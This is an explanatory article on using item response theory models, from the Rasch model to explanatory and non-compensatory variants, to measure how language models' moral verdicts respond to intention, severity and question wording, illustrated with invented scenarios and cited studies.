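# Explanatory Item Response Models of Language Models' Moral Judgments

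## Moral judgments as a table of answers

An explanatory item response model is a statistical model that predicts answers to questions from who is answering and from described features of the question, each with a numerical weight. It belongs to item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational testing, where examiners use them to compare candidates who answered different sets of questions. Applied to moral judgments, such a model estimates how much a verdict shifts when the harm is more severe or the act is deliberate, and how much it shifts when only the wording or the order of the answer options changes. Here, the answers come from language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

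In 1927, Thurstone's *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* used techniques from psychophysics, the study of how sensations such as brightness grow with their physical causes. According to *The Measurement of Value*, he scaled the relative seriousness of offenses. *Stages of moral judgment development* later applied IRT to 55,319 human records of the Defining Issues Test, which asks people to rank statements by their importance to six moral stories, and found that the developmental stages fell roughly in the order the underlying theory predicts. Researchers have since fitted explanatory models to language models' results on knowledge and coding tests, and others have run controlled experiments on language models' moral judgments, but no published study yet fully combines the two approaches.

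### The response table

Take one small story. Dana promised a neighbour to repair a loose step before the weekend. On Saturday the step was still loose, and the neighbour fell. In one version Dana forgot; in another Dana remembered and decided not to bother. The neighbour comes away with a bruise or with a broken hip. Crossing intention with severity gives four scenarios, and each ends with the same question: did Dana do something wrong, yes or no? (Intention here concerns only the promise. In no version does Dana want the neighbour to fall.)

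In IRT, each scenario is an item, and whoever answers is a respondent. When the respondents are people, the results usually form a table with one row per person and one column per item, with a 1 where the person condemned the action and a 0 elsewhere. With language models, each cell can hold many answers. A tester can repeat an item with different wording, answer labels or label order, starting a new conversation each time so that the model can't see its earlier answers. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question a hundred times may produce 73 "yes" answers and 27 "no" answers.

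Suppose respondents A and B answer each item a hundred times with "yes" printed first and a hundred times with "no" printed first. The figures below are invented counts of the answers that condemn Dana.

| Respondent and form | Forgot, bruise | Forgot, broken hip | Deliberate, bruise | Deliberate, broken hip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "yes" first | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 |
| A, "no" first | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 |
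| B, "yes" first | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 |
| B, "no" first | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 |

B condemns more often than A throughout. Both condemn more often when the neglect is deliberate, when the injury is worse, and when "yes" is listed first, although the order of the answers is irrelevant to Dana's case.

Real tables vary widely in shape. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) started from 5,255 questions in eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models, and collected one answer for each pairing. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) used twenty moral dilemmas and ten language models in 23 configurations, but asked each question in many logically equivalent forms and collected 1.35 million answers. The large number of answers makes each cell precise but does not add dilemmas, so Huang treats the dilemma as the unit of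 inference, with at most eighteen in any one contrast.

Before fitting a model, statisticians usually rearrange the table so that each answer has its own row. De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011) use this layout in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*, with columns that identify the respondent and the item. Additional columns can record intention, severity and answer order so that the model can include these features.

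### Log-odds

Percentages are an awkward unit for comparing these cells. With "yes" first, the gap between A and B is 23 points on the mildest item and 7 points on the gravest. B may be no less different from A on the gravest item; there is simply little room left below 100. IRT therefore works with the odds, the probability of condemning divided by the probability of not condemning, and takes their natural logarithm. The result is the logit, or log-odds:

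logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0. Logits of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to probabilities of about 73%, 88% and 95%, and logits of −1 and −2 to about 27% and 12%. On this scale, B is one unit above A in every column of the table. Adding one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.72 from any starting point, and any sum of effects gives a probability between 0 and 100%.

De Boeck and colleagues describe a model that generates an answer in three steps. It adds up the effects of the predictors to get a log-odds value, converts that value into a probability, then draws a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. The item response models discussed below differ only in what goes into the sum.

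### Trait, threshold and discrimination

The simplest of them is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives one number to each respondent and one to each item:

logit P(respondent r condemns item i) = θᵣ − bᵢ

The latent trait, θ (theta), is an unobserved quantity on which respondents differ. The item's threshold, b, is the trait level at which a respondent condemns the item half the time. In an ability test, the trait is skill and b is difficulty. Wilson and De Boeck, in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, compare the respondent to a hurdler and the item to a hurdle, which the hurdler clears half the time when their ability matches its height.

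To apply this to Dana, we average the log-odds over the two printing orders. Respondent A's averages on the four items, from left to right, are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and B's are each one higher. If we set A's θ to 0, the thresholds are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and B's θ is 1. Even a lenient respondent often condemns an item with a low threshold.

Putting A at zero was an arbitrary choice, because adding ten to every θ and every b would leave the differences between them, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the latent scale has no origin or unit of its own. The analyst must therefore fix both by convention, and a θ of 1 has meaning only on the scale that produced it. Publications also differ in the sign they give the item's number. Wilson and De Boeck subtract it and read it as difficulty,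 while De Boeck and colleagues add it and read it as easiness.

The model also assumes local independence, meaning that once θ is known, a respondent's answer to one item carries no further information about the answer to another. Human moral judgments can violate this assumption. *Reluctance to Downplay* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2025) reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults, in which people who judged a grave transgression before a lesser one often condemned the lesser one just as strongly, whereas people who judged them in the opposite order readily distinguished the two. A tester of language models can prevent this order effect by sending every question as a separate request, as Huang did. The assumption can still fail if some respondents care unusually much about intention, because their answers to all the deliberate versions will then be correlated in a way that one θ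 cannot account for.

Rasch's equation lets every item react equally strongly to the trait. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) drops that restriction and gives each item a discrimination, a:

logit P(respondent r condemns item i) = aᵢ(θᵣ − bᵢ)

An item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of condemnation changes as the trait passes the threshold. If two items both have a threshold of −0.5, but one has a = 2 and the other a = 0.5, then between θ = −1 and θ = 0 the chance of condemnation rises from 27% to 73% on the first item and only from 44% to 56% on the second. The more lenient respondent, at θ = −1, is therefore more likely to condemn the second item, while the stricter one, at θ = 0, is more likely to condemn the first. When discriminations differ, thresholds alone don't rank the items for every respondent.

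Psychometricians disagree on principle about whether to let discrimination vary between items. Wilson and De Boeck distinguish two traditions. Researchers in the prescriptive tradition keep to the Rasch model because its comparisons between respondents do not depend on which items are in the test, while those in the empirical tradition add parameters until the model fits. For language models, the data so far favour adding a discrimination parameter for each item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within each of their eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

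Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that such estimates are fragile. They split their language models into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating items in one half still discriminated well in the other. On one benchmark, those items kept 28% of their apparent discrimination. Mild prior assumptions, which pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values, raised the figure to 68%. Items that every respondent answers alike are useless for this purpose, and they removed them. A moral example would be an item about gratuitous torture that every language model condemns. Such an item may matter a great deal for safety, but its threshold lies below all the respondents and cannot be located from the table.

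Steepness can belong to the respondent as well. Huang fits a logistic curve in which the respondent's leaning on a dilemma is divided by a number s, called decisiveness. With a small s the verdict snaps from one side to the other near a tie; with a large s it hedges. (Huang writes θ for the leaning on a single dilemma, which in the notation used here is closer to θ − b than to θ.)

### When no answer is correct

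These equations don't require a right answer. De Boeck and colleagues illustrate their software with a questionnaire on verbal aggression, in which 316 people responded to 24 items such as "A bus fails to stop for me. I would want to curse". The items combine four frustrating situations, three reactions (cursing, scolding and shouting), and wanting to react that way versus doing so. When Wilson and De Boeck fitted the Rasch model, the item thresholds ranged from −1.75 to 2.97. People also differed a good deal. If one person had a 50% chance of endorsing an item, someone one standard deviation higher had an 80% chance.

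Wilson and De Boeck use "propensity" for whatever such a test measures. For moral verdicts, a fair name is readiness to condemn, and the item's difficulty becomes its threshold for condemnation. They also offer a reversed reading for the aggression data, in which the person has a threshold for losing their temper, the situation has a power to provoke, and the response depends on the gap between them. This reading carries over well to moral verdicts. Dana's deliberate neglect has more power to provoke condemnation than Dana's forgetting, and a lenient respondent needs more provocation before condemning either.

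A respondent that condemned everybody, including people who had kept their promises, would have the highest θ, so a high θ does not imply good judgment. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses this problem for traits such as risk aversion and norm compliance by replacing the rising curve with a two-sided one, on which a respondent can fail an item by having too little or too much of the trait. The two-sided curve suits a table that records success, but a table that records only verdicts can keep the rising curve, as long as readers don't treat θ as a measure of quality.

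The name "readiness to condemn" also doesn't guarantee that θ measures condemnation. In the table above, "yes" always means that Dana did wrong, so a language model that tended to answer "yes" to any question would look severe. If the tester asked instead whether Dana's conduct was acceptable, the same model would look lenient.

One number per respondent may not be enough. The Rasch model would give the same θ to two respondents that condemn Dana equally often overall, even if one reacts strongly to the broken hip and the other to the decision not to bother. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that language models differ systematically in which items favour them, and adds a distance between each respondent and each item to the equation.

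### Describing and explaining

The four thresholds show that respondents condemn deliberate neglect that leads to a broken hip more readily than forgetting that leads to a bruise, but they don't explain why. Wilson and De Boeck call this kind of model descriptive. An explanatory model uses properties of the items to predict the thresholds, properties of the respondents to predict the trait, or both. Wilson and De Boeck call a model that does both doubly explanatory. For language models, the respondent properties could include size, developer or whether the model reasons at length before answering.

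Dana's thresholds follow a simple rule because the numbers are invented. Each threshold starts at 1.5 and drops by 2 if the neglect was deliberate and by 1 if the hip broke. The linear logistic test model, the standard tool for this, treats each threshold as a weighted sum of this kind. A feature's weight is the change it makes in the log-odds of condemnation, which is 2 for intention and 1 for severity. Printing order can be added to the same sum, also with a weight of 1. For respondents A and B, moving "yes" to the top of the list therefore changes the log-odds as much as turning a bruise into a broken hip.

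An additive explanatory model saves more parameters as the number of features grows. Six two-valued features produce 64 scenarios, for which a descriptive Rasch model needs 64 thresholds and the explanatory model needs only seven parameters. The explanatory model can also predict the threshold of a scenario that no respondent has seen, which the descriptive model cannot do. However, it relies on the strong assumption that the features' effects add up, which may not hold for real verdicts.

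### What separation would require

The central question is whether the weights of moral features can be separated from the weights of form features. Careless design can make this impossible. Suppose the tester had printed "yes" first in both deliberate versions and "no" first in both versions where Dana forgot. Respondent A would then have condemned Dana 12 and 27 times for forgetting and 73 and 88 times for deliberate neglect. The gap in log-odds would be 3 instead of 2, and a reader could not tell from the table that a third of it came from the order of the answers. A crossed design, in which every scenario appears in every form, removes this ambiguity.

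The analysis can succeed even if form affects the answers. Huang found at least one detectable form effect in each of the 23 configurations, so requiring no effect would be unrealistic at present. A form effect that shifts every item equally still allows comparisons between items. A form effect that changes from item to item would be a problem, for example if intention had a weight of 2 when "yes" comes first and almost no weight when "no" does. The weights of moral features should therefore stay stable across forms, including forms not used to fit the model.

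Steadiness alone is too easy to achieve, because a respondent can be perfectly steady by ignoring a scenario's content. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested for this by making small edits that change a scenario's meaning. One item described a person who always pays off debts before "buying things for themselves"; the edited version ended with "buying food for their children". The average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32. The rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model, only moved from 3.7 to 3.81, so a test of robustness to wording would have scored it highly on this item.

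The weights should also predict verdicts on new stories. If intention has a weight of 2 in the case of the loose step, an analyst can use that weight to predict the verdicts on a borrowed car that was never returned or a missed hospital visit, and then check the predictions. A weight that works only for Dana may reflect some phrase in Dana's story, and repeated sampling from the same four scenarios would not reveal that.

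## How item features enter the model

The linear logistic test model (LLTM), which Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973, puts the weighted sum of features into the Rasch equation in place of the separate thresholds:

logit P(respondent r condemns item i) = θᵣ + w₀ + w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the scenario, each w is that feature's weight, and w₀ is an intercept. The item's threshold is the negative of everything after θᵣ.

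Suppose a cyclist knocks down a pedestrian, by accident or on purpose, and the pedestrian gets a scraped knee or a fractured skull. Intention equals 1 if the cyclist acted on purpose, severity equals 1 if the skull is fractured, and each is otherwise 0. Let the intercept be −1.5, the weight of intention 1.2 and the weight of severity 0.8.

| Scenario | Intercept plus weights | Chance of condemnation at θ = 0 | At θ = 1 |
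|---|---|---|---|
| Minor accident | −1.5 | 18% | 38% |
| Grave accident | −1.5 + 0.8 = −0.7 | 33% | 57% |
| Minor intended harm | −1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3 | 43% | 67% |
| Grave intended harm | −1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 0.5 | 62% | 82% |

Intention multiplies the odds of condemnation by 3.3 and severity multiplies them by 2.2, for every respondent and at either level of the other feature. The intercept describes the minor accident only because that scenario is coded 0 on both features. Coding the two versions of each feature as −½ and ½ instead changes the intercept to −0.5, which describes the average scenario, and leaves both weights unchanged.

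### The item error term

The LLTM assumes that the coded features explain all the differences between items. If a driver deliberately runs a rival off the road and fractures the rival's skull, that story has the same codes as the cyclist's worst case, so the LLTM gives it the same 62%. Real stories differ in many ways that nobody has coded, so the assumption usually fails. De Boeck and colleagues compare the LLTM to a regression that must explain all the variance, and add that analysts almost always reject the LLTM.

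Such a rejection can occur even when the features explain most of the variation in item thresholds, as it did for the verbal aggression questionnaire. Wilson and De Boeck replaced the questionnaire's 24 item parameters with five numbers: an intercept, one weight for who was to blame, one for wanting versus doing, and two for the kind of reaction. The fit became clearly worse (χ² = 159.6 on 19 degrees of freedom), but the thresholds rebuilt from the five numbers correlated 0.94 with those of the Rasch model. For wanting to scold when the bus fails to stop, the rebuilt value was −0.70 and the Rasch value −0.57. A sample of 316 people was enough to detect the variation that the features missed. Language models can answer the same item thousands of times, so even a trivial amount of unexplained variation will lead to rejection.

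The remedy is to let each item deviate from its prediction:

logit P(respondent r condemns item i) = θᵣ + w₀ + w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + εᵢ

The errors ε follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation that the analyst estimates. If that standard deviation is 0.5, then 95% of stories about grave intended harm have log-odds between about −0.5 and 1.5 for a respondent at θ = 0. These correspond to chances of condemnation from 38% to 82%, with the earlier figure of 62% in the middle.

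Leaving out the error term also makes the standard errors of the weights too small. Without it, Wilson and De Boeck estimated the effect of someone else being to blame at 1.03, with a standard error of 0.06. De Boeck and colleagues fitted the same questionnaire with an error term and got nearly the same effect, 1.06, but a standard error of 0.13. For wanting versus doing, the standard error rose from 0.06 to 0.16. The questionnaire yields 7,584 answers but contains only 24 items, and a model without item error treats every answer as new evidence about the features' effects. The difference could be far larger in a study of language models, where it is easy to collect many answers about a small number of stories.

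De Boeck and colleagues let the error differ between types of item, and found an error standard deviation of 0.21 for the wanting items and 0.46 for the doing items. The same features therefore predicted what people said they would do less accurately than what they wanted to do. A moral test could make the same comparison between, for example, accidental and deliberate harms, but it would need several stories for each combination of features. With only four scenarios, a model with one intercept and two weights has one degree of freedom left for estimating the error.

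### Respondents that weigh features differently

So far every respondent has the same weights and differs only in overall readiness to condemn. Rijmen and De Boeck (2002), in *The Random Weights Linear Logistic Test Model*, generalized Fischer's model by letting the weights themselves vary. For the cyclist, the equation becomes:

logit P = θᵣ + w₀ + (w₁ + u₁ᵣ) · intention + (w₂ + u₂ᵣ) · severity + εᵢ

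The average weight of intention is w₁, and u₁ᵣ is respondent r's deviation from that average. Statisticians call a weight that varies across respondents a random slope. For example, respondents C and D could both have a θ of 0, but C gives intention a weight of 2.0 and ignores severity, while D gives intention a weight of 0.4 and severity a weight of 1.6.

| Weights | Minor accident | Grave accident | Minor intended harm | Grave intended harm |
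|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 18% | 18% | 62% | 62% |
| D | 18% | 52% | 25% | 62% |
| Average of C and D | 18% | 33% | 43% | 62% |

C and D agree on the mildest and gravest cases but rank the two in between in opposite orders. A model with fixed weights would describe both by the bottom row, which fits neither. The spread of the weights is often as informative as their average, because an average weight of 1.2 can come from a population that agrees or one that is split.

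A model with a general trait θ can't also include a separate random weight for every value of every feature. If "accident" and "on purpose" each had their own weight, raising both by one and lowering θ by one would not change any prediction. With two-valued features, the most the model can include without further restrictions is a single random intercept, plus one random slope for each feature.

Each slope also adds correlations with the others. Two features require three variances and three correlations, while six features require seven variances and 21 correlations. A sample of ten or twenty language models, several of them closely related, isn't enough to estimate these 28 numbers reliably. A tester with few respondents can instead treat each respondent's weights as fixed and estimate them from its answers to many stories, but the results then don't generalize to language models outside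 the sample.

An analyst can also look for types of respondent. *Multidimensional Classification of Examinees* (Choi and Wilson, 2015) combines random weights with a mixture model, which sorts respondents into unobserved classes and defines each class by how item features affect its members' responses. Applied to moral verdicts, the model might separate a class that responds mainly to intention from one that responds mainly to harm. The analyst would have to test whether language models fall into classes at all or vary continuously.

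### Features of the respondents

The trait can have predictors of its own:

θᵣ = v₁ · reasoningᵣ + v₂ · sizeᵣ + developer effect + eᵣ

In this equation, "reasoning" indicates whether the language model works through the problem at length before answering, and e is the part of its readiness to condemn that the predictors don't explain. If v₁ were −0.5, switching reasoning on would lower the chance of condemning the grave intended harm from 62% to 50%. Combining this equation with the LLTM gives Wilson and De Boeck's doubly explanatory model. Their basic version includes an error term for respondents but not for items, an asymmetry they call unnecessary.

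Respondent features may explain little. In the aggression data, people one standard deviation higher on a separate measure of anger had 1.32 times the odds of endorsing an item, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. Anger accounted for about 4% of the variance between people. The weights of the item features hardly changed when Wilson and De Boeck added the respondent features.

Developer is still worth including because the usual software assumes that the trait follows one normal distribution. Wilson and De Boeck point out that this assumption fails when groups have different averages, and ten language models from three developers could easily form three clusters.

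A tester can't vary a language model's developer separately from its size, because no other company offers the same model. When a model can run with reasoning on or off, however, the two settings form a controlled comparison. Both sets of answers still come from one language model, and the equation should reflect that. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) handles a similar structure in coding agents, which combine a language model with a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and prompts. Bulut writes an agent's ability as the sum of three terms, one for the language model, one for the scaffold and one for that particular pair. A moral study could replace the scaffold with the reasoning setting. A large pair term would then mean that reasoning makes some language models harsher and others more lenient.

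Bulut's analysis also shows that the decomposition is less reliable when language models and scaffolds are not crossed. On one coding leaderboard, 93 of 111 language models appeared with only one scaffold, so for most agents the statistical model's prior assumptions largely determined how much credit went to the language model and how much to the scaffold.

### Interactions

In the LLTM, the effects of the features add up unless the analyst includes an interaction. The analyst can let intention matter more when the injury is grave by adding the product of the two features as a third feature. If the product has a weight of 0.6, the log-odds of condemnation for the grave intended harm rise from 0.5 to 1.1 and the probability rises from 62% to 75%, while the values for the other three scenarios do not change.

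Including the product changes the meaning of the other weights. With the features coded 0 and 1, the intention weight of 1.2 now applies only to a scraped knee, and the weight for a fractured skull is 1.8. If the features were coded −½ and ½ instead, the intention weight would be 1.5, the average of the two. Two analysts could correctly report different intention weights from the same verdicts, so they need to report the coding along with the weight.

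Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. In the first table, which has no product term, intention raises condemnation from 18% to 43% for the minor harm and from 33% to 62% for the grave one. These gains are about 24 and 29 percentage points, so a reader looking only at percentages could conclude that intention and severity reinforce each other. A claim about moral reasoning shouldn't rest on an interaction that appears on only one scale. An interaction that reverses the order of the verdicts, so that a feature aggravates in one setting and excuses in another, remains after any such change of scale.

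Products can also combine a feature of the respondent with a feature of the item. *Explanatory Response Models* (De Boeck and Wilson, 2018) lists properties of respondent-item pairs as a third kind of predictor, alongside properties of persons and of items. For instance, the product of reasoning and intention tests whether language models give intention more weight when they reason at length, and so explains part of the random slope.

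In educational testing, a term like this is a warning sign because it reveals differential item functioning, in which groups with the same trait level answer an item differently. De Boeck and colleagues found this in the aggression questionnaire. The log-odds of saying they would actually curse or scold were 1.0 higher for men than for women with the same overall level of aggression. A test designer who wants one fair score would revise or drop those eight items. In a study of moral judgment, the same pattern could be the main finding if it comes from the items' content rather than their form.

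### Ratings instead of yes or no

Many moral questionnaires ask how wrong an act was. For ordered answers, the analyst replaces the single intercept with a series of cut points, one between each pair of neighbouring ratings:

logit P(rating above k) = θᵣ + w₁ · intention + w₂ · severity + εᵢ − cₖ

Suppose the ratings are "not wrong", "slightly wrong", "wrong" and "very wrong", with cut points at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. For the grave intended harm, θ is 0 and the weights sum to 2.0. The chance of a rating above "not wrong" is 62%, as before. The chance of a rating above "slightly wrong" is 38%, and the chance of "very wrong" is 18%. Starting from 100%, subtracting each chance from the one before it gives 38%, 24% and 20% for the first three ratings, which leaves 18% for "very wrong".

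One set of weights now shifts the whole distribution of ratings, which uses more information than a yes or no. This assumes that intention has the same effect at every cut point, which would be false for a respondent that reserves "very wrong" for deliberate acts. Language models may also differ in how they use the scale, for instance by avoiding its ends. If all respondents share one set of cut points, this difference can be mistaken for a moral one.

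### Features that change discrimination

A feature can do more than move an item's threshold. It can also make the item sharper or blurrier. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Polytomous Explanatory Item Response Models for Item Discrimination*, give discrimination a regression equation of its own. In the yes-or-no case, with the intercept, the weighted features and the item error collected in one term fᵢ, the model is:

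logit P = aᵢ(θᵣ + fᵢ)

ln aᵢ = g₀ + g₁zᵢ + ζᵢ

Here z is the feature that may affect discrimination, g₁ is its weight, and ζ is the error. The logarithm keeps every discrimination above zero.

They applied the ordinal version to four surveys in which adults rated the social and emotional skills of 1,000 preschool children. Some items described a skill ("pays attention to what you say") and others a problem ("has temper tantrums"). On two surveys, the problem items discriminated less, by 23% and 33%. One of these two surveys listed all its positive items first and switched to negative ones at item 47 of 76. Discrimination dropped by about 30% at the switch, without a matching change in how hard the items were to read. This makes it plausible that negative framing lowers discrimination, although the researchers concede that the switch itself may have caused the drop instead.

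The other two surveys, however, showed no clear effect. When Gilbert and colleagues let every item have its own spacing of cut points, one of the two negative effects was no longer statistically significant, and a positive effect on another survey became significant. They also cite a personality study that found higher discrimination for negative wording on four of five subscales, though without standard errors. The direction of such an effect should therefore be estimated separately for each test.

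Discrimination multiplies everything inside the brackets, including the moral weights. Suppose a negatively worded question ("Was it not wrong of the cyclist…?") lowers a from 1 to 0.67. The effective weight of intention falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and that of severity from 0.8 to about 0.5. The probability rises from 18% to 27% for the minor accident and falls from 62% to 58% for the grave intended harm. If discrimination were fixed at 1, the respondent would appear to give less weight to intention under the negative wording, when in fact all its verdicts have moved closer to 50%.

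The choice between the Rasch and two-parameter models can also change which item features appear to matter. *Past perspectives and new opportunities for the explanatory item response model* compared the two on word-reading data and found that different features made a unique contribution in each. An analyst of moral verdicts would do well to fit both models and place the most trust in features that contribute in both.

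### When one component blocks the verdict

Because the model adds up the weights, one feature can make up for another. If severity had more degrees, each worth 0.8, an accident four degrees worse than the scraped knee would have log-odds of 1.7 and an 85% chance of condemnation. Some respondents may instead treat an accident as nobody's fault and not condemn it, however terrible the result.

A non-compensatory model expresses this by multiplying probabilities:

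P(condemn) = P(the agent is to blame) × P(the harm is serious enough)

Suppose a respondent blames the cyclist with probability 0.1 for an accident and 0.9 for a deliberate collision, and finds four degrees of injury serious enough with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The probabilities multiply, so the respondent condemns the accident 2%, 5%, 8% and 9% of the time, and the deliberate collision 18%, 45%, 72% and 81% of the time. However serious the injury, the respondent condemns the accident at most 10% of the time.

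The logic is familiar from tests of ability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate both AI systems and tasks on several scales and give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 facing a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure, because the second ability falls short and the surplus on the third is no help. (For practical forecasts they prefer a classifier trained on the demand ratings.)

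Two versions of each feature are too few to distinguish a blocked verdict from an ordinary interaction. They give four scenarios and so four percentages, which an intercept, two weights and a product term can always reproduce exactly. Testing more degrees of severity separates the two explanations. The multiplying model predicts that condemnation of accidents levels off below a ceiling as severity increases, while an additive model with a product term predicts that its log-odds keep climbing steadily, unless severity has no weight at all for accidents. A tester who suspects blocking should therefore include accidents with extreme consequences, even if they seem far-fetched.

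### Too little and too much

The two-sided model in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* also multiplies two logistic curves, but both of them concern the same trait. Each question has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and a respondent succeeds if its trait lies in the band between them:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The function σ converts log-odds into a probability. The first curve lowers the probability of a good answer when the respondent has too little of the trait, and the second lowers it when the respondent has too much. If the trait is strictness about rules, a respondent with no regard for rules may do well on a question about parking illegally to get a bleeding child into hospital, while a very strict one fails. For a question about tax returns, the range of strictness that leads to good answers would be higher.

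The bare product of the two curves peaks below 1, and the peak gets lower as the band narrows. The model corrects this by making the curves steeper for narrow bands and setting A so that success is certain at the midpoint. For a band from −2 to 4 and a basic slope of 1, the chance of success is 6% at θ = −4, about 52% at −2 and 100% at 1, then falls symmetrically. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve drops out and the ordinary two-parameter model remains.

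Unusually, GPT-4.1 uses a written rubric to assign each question its band in this model. The model estimates no feature weights, only θ, separately for each respondent. Any annotation error directly affects the estimates of θ.

One test of the method used system prompts to push twelve language models to seven levels on each of four traits: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. In most cases the estimated trait correlated at 0.9 or more with the intended level, though for one language model the correlation for introversion was only 0.12. This test was fairly easy because the questions offered an answer written for each end of the trait. A harder test was to predict success on existing benchmarks not designed around these traits. Adding trait annotations to ability annotations improved predictions on unseen benchmarks by 0.019,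 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and had almost no effect within familiar benchmarks.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li et al., 2026) extended the approach to 28 traits, including values such as benevolence, conformity and tradition. A second language model, working from the rubrics alone, recovered the intended band exactly for 30.5% of 8,374 questions and to within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Every intended band reaches one end of the seven-level scale, so a respondent on that scale can fail a given question in only one direction. An ordinary logistic curve could therefore describe these questions about as well as a two-sided curve, so the battery provides little evidence that two-sided curves are necessary.

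The two-sided curve predicts whether a respondent answers correctly, so it requires an answer key. A non-compensatory model can describe how a respondent reaches a verdict even when there is no answer key.

### Fitting the models

Up to the point where discrimination varies, all the yes-or-no models that add up their terms are generalized linear mixed models. They are regressions for non-normal data in which some effects are fixed numbers and others follow a distribution. The R package lme4 fits them, and a companion package, eirm, offers a simpler way to call it for item response data. The model for the cyclist, with an interaction, random slopes, item error and one respondent feature, takes one line:

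`condemn ~ intention * severity + reasoning + (1 + intention + severity | respondent) + (1 | scenario)`

The star adds both features and their product to the model. The first bracket gives each respondent its own θ and two weights, and the second gives each scenario its error term. When a language model has answered the same question many times, the analyst can enter the count of condemnations instead of single answers. It is then wise to add a term for each pairing of respondent and scenario. Otherwise the program treats a hundred repeats of one question as a hundred independent pieces of evidence about the respondent's weights.

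lme4 looks for the parameter values that make the observed answers most likely, averaging over the random effects with a shortcut called the Laplace approximation. It is fast, and Bulut's fits to 83,000 coding results took a few minutes each. It can slightly understate how much respondents vary. On the aggression data De Boeck and colleagues got a variance of 1.90, where more exact methods gave 1.98.

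Small samples of respondents can also make interval estimates unreliable. When Bulut simulated leaderboards with 15 language models and 6 scaffolds, the 95% intervals for combinations left out of the fitting covered the true value only 82% to 92% of the time. Testing whether a slope varies across respondents also needs care, because a variance can't be negative, which puts zero at the edge of the possible values. De Boeck and colleagues explain that the ordinary likelihood ratio test then gives p-values that are too large, so an analyst who relies on it may overlook real differences between respondents.

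Weights from different models are not directly comparable, even when the models are fitted to the same data. In the aggression example, the variance between people was 1.98 under the Rasch model and 1.86 under the LLTM. Wilson and De Boeck attribute this difference to the whole log-odds scale shrinking a little when the item features explain the items imperfectly. Ratios, such as the weight of intention divided by that of severity, are safer to compare.

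lme4 can't estimate discriminations, and it handles ratings only if the analyst can break them down into a series of yes-or-no steps. For these, Gilbert and colleagues use brms, an R package for Bayesian models. It combines the data with prior distributions, which state in advance which values are plausible, and draws thousands of samples from the resulting distribution of parameters. Their code includes random slopes and equations for discrimination. A fit with 1,000 respondents takes hours, where simpler models take minutes or seconds.

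The priors can help when there are only a dozen respondents, because they keep the slope variances from reaching implausible values. But with so few respondents, the priors also influence the results, so an analyst should refit the model with wider and narrower priors to see whether the conclusions about intention and severity change.

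## Choosing and coding the moral features

An explanatory model can estimate a feature's weight only if the analyst has coded that feature. Moral psychologists have spent decades varying one detail of a story at a time and recording how people's verdicts change. Their results are the best available guide to which features to code.

### Intention and outcome

The word "intention" covers both what a person expects and what a person wants. Cushman (2008) separated the two in *Crime and punishment*. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she believes the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether her partner gets burned or happens to let go. Cushman crossed these three features in eight stories, which made 64 versions, and asked each group of people a different question. The table gives the share of the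 variation between versions of a story that each feature explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People gave the outcome little weight when they judged wrongness and much more when they assigned blame or punishment. If a tester asked one language model whether a cyclist did wrong and another how much blame the cyclist deserves, the estimated weights for outcome severity could differ even if both models would answer the same question alike. The tester should ask every respondent the same question, or cross the question with the other features.

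The human data used for comparison must also come from people who saw the items the way the model did. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, the outcome's effect on blame fell by about half when the same people judged both the lucky and the unlucky version. A language model that answers every item in a new conversation never sees the other version, so its feature weights should be compared with those of people who saw only one.

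Cushman's features had mostly additive effects, as the LLTM assumes. In the blame condition, each significant interaction explained less than 0.1% of the variation. He then rewrote the harmless endings so that the partner lets go of Jenny's metal but picks up another hot piece and gets burned anyway. With these endings, whether Jenny caused the burn explained 56% of the variation in blame, and its interaction with belief explained another 5%. People blamed a would-be attacker less when the victim was harmed in some other way than when nobody was hurt at all. A zero for "harm caused" can therefore mean either that nobody was hurt or that the victim was harmed in some other way, and the codebook has to specify which.

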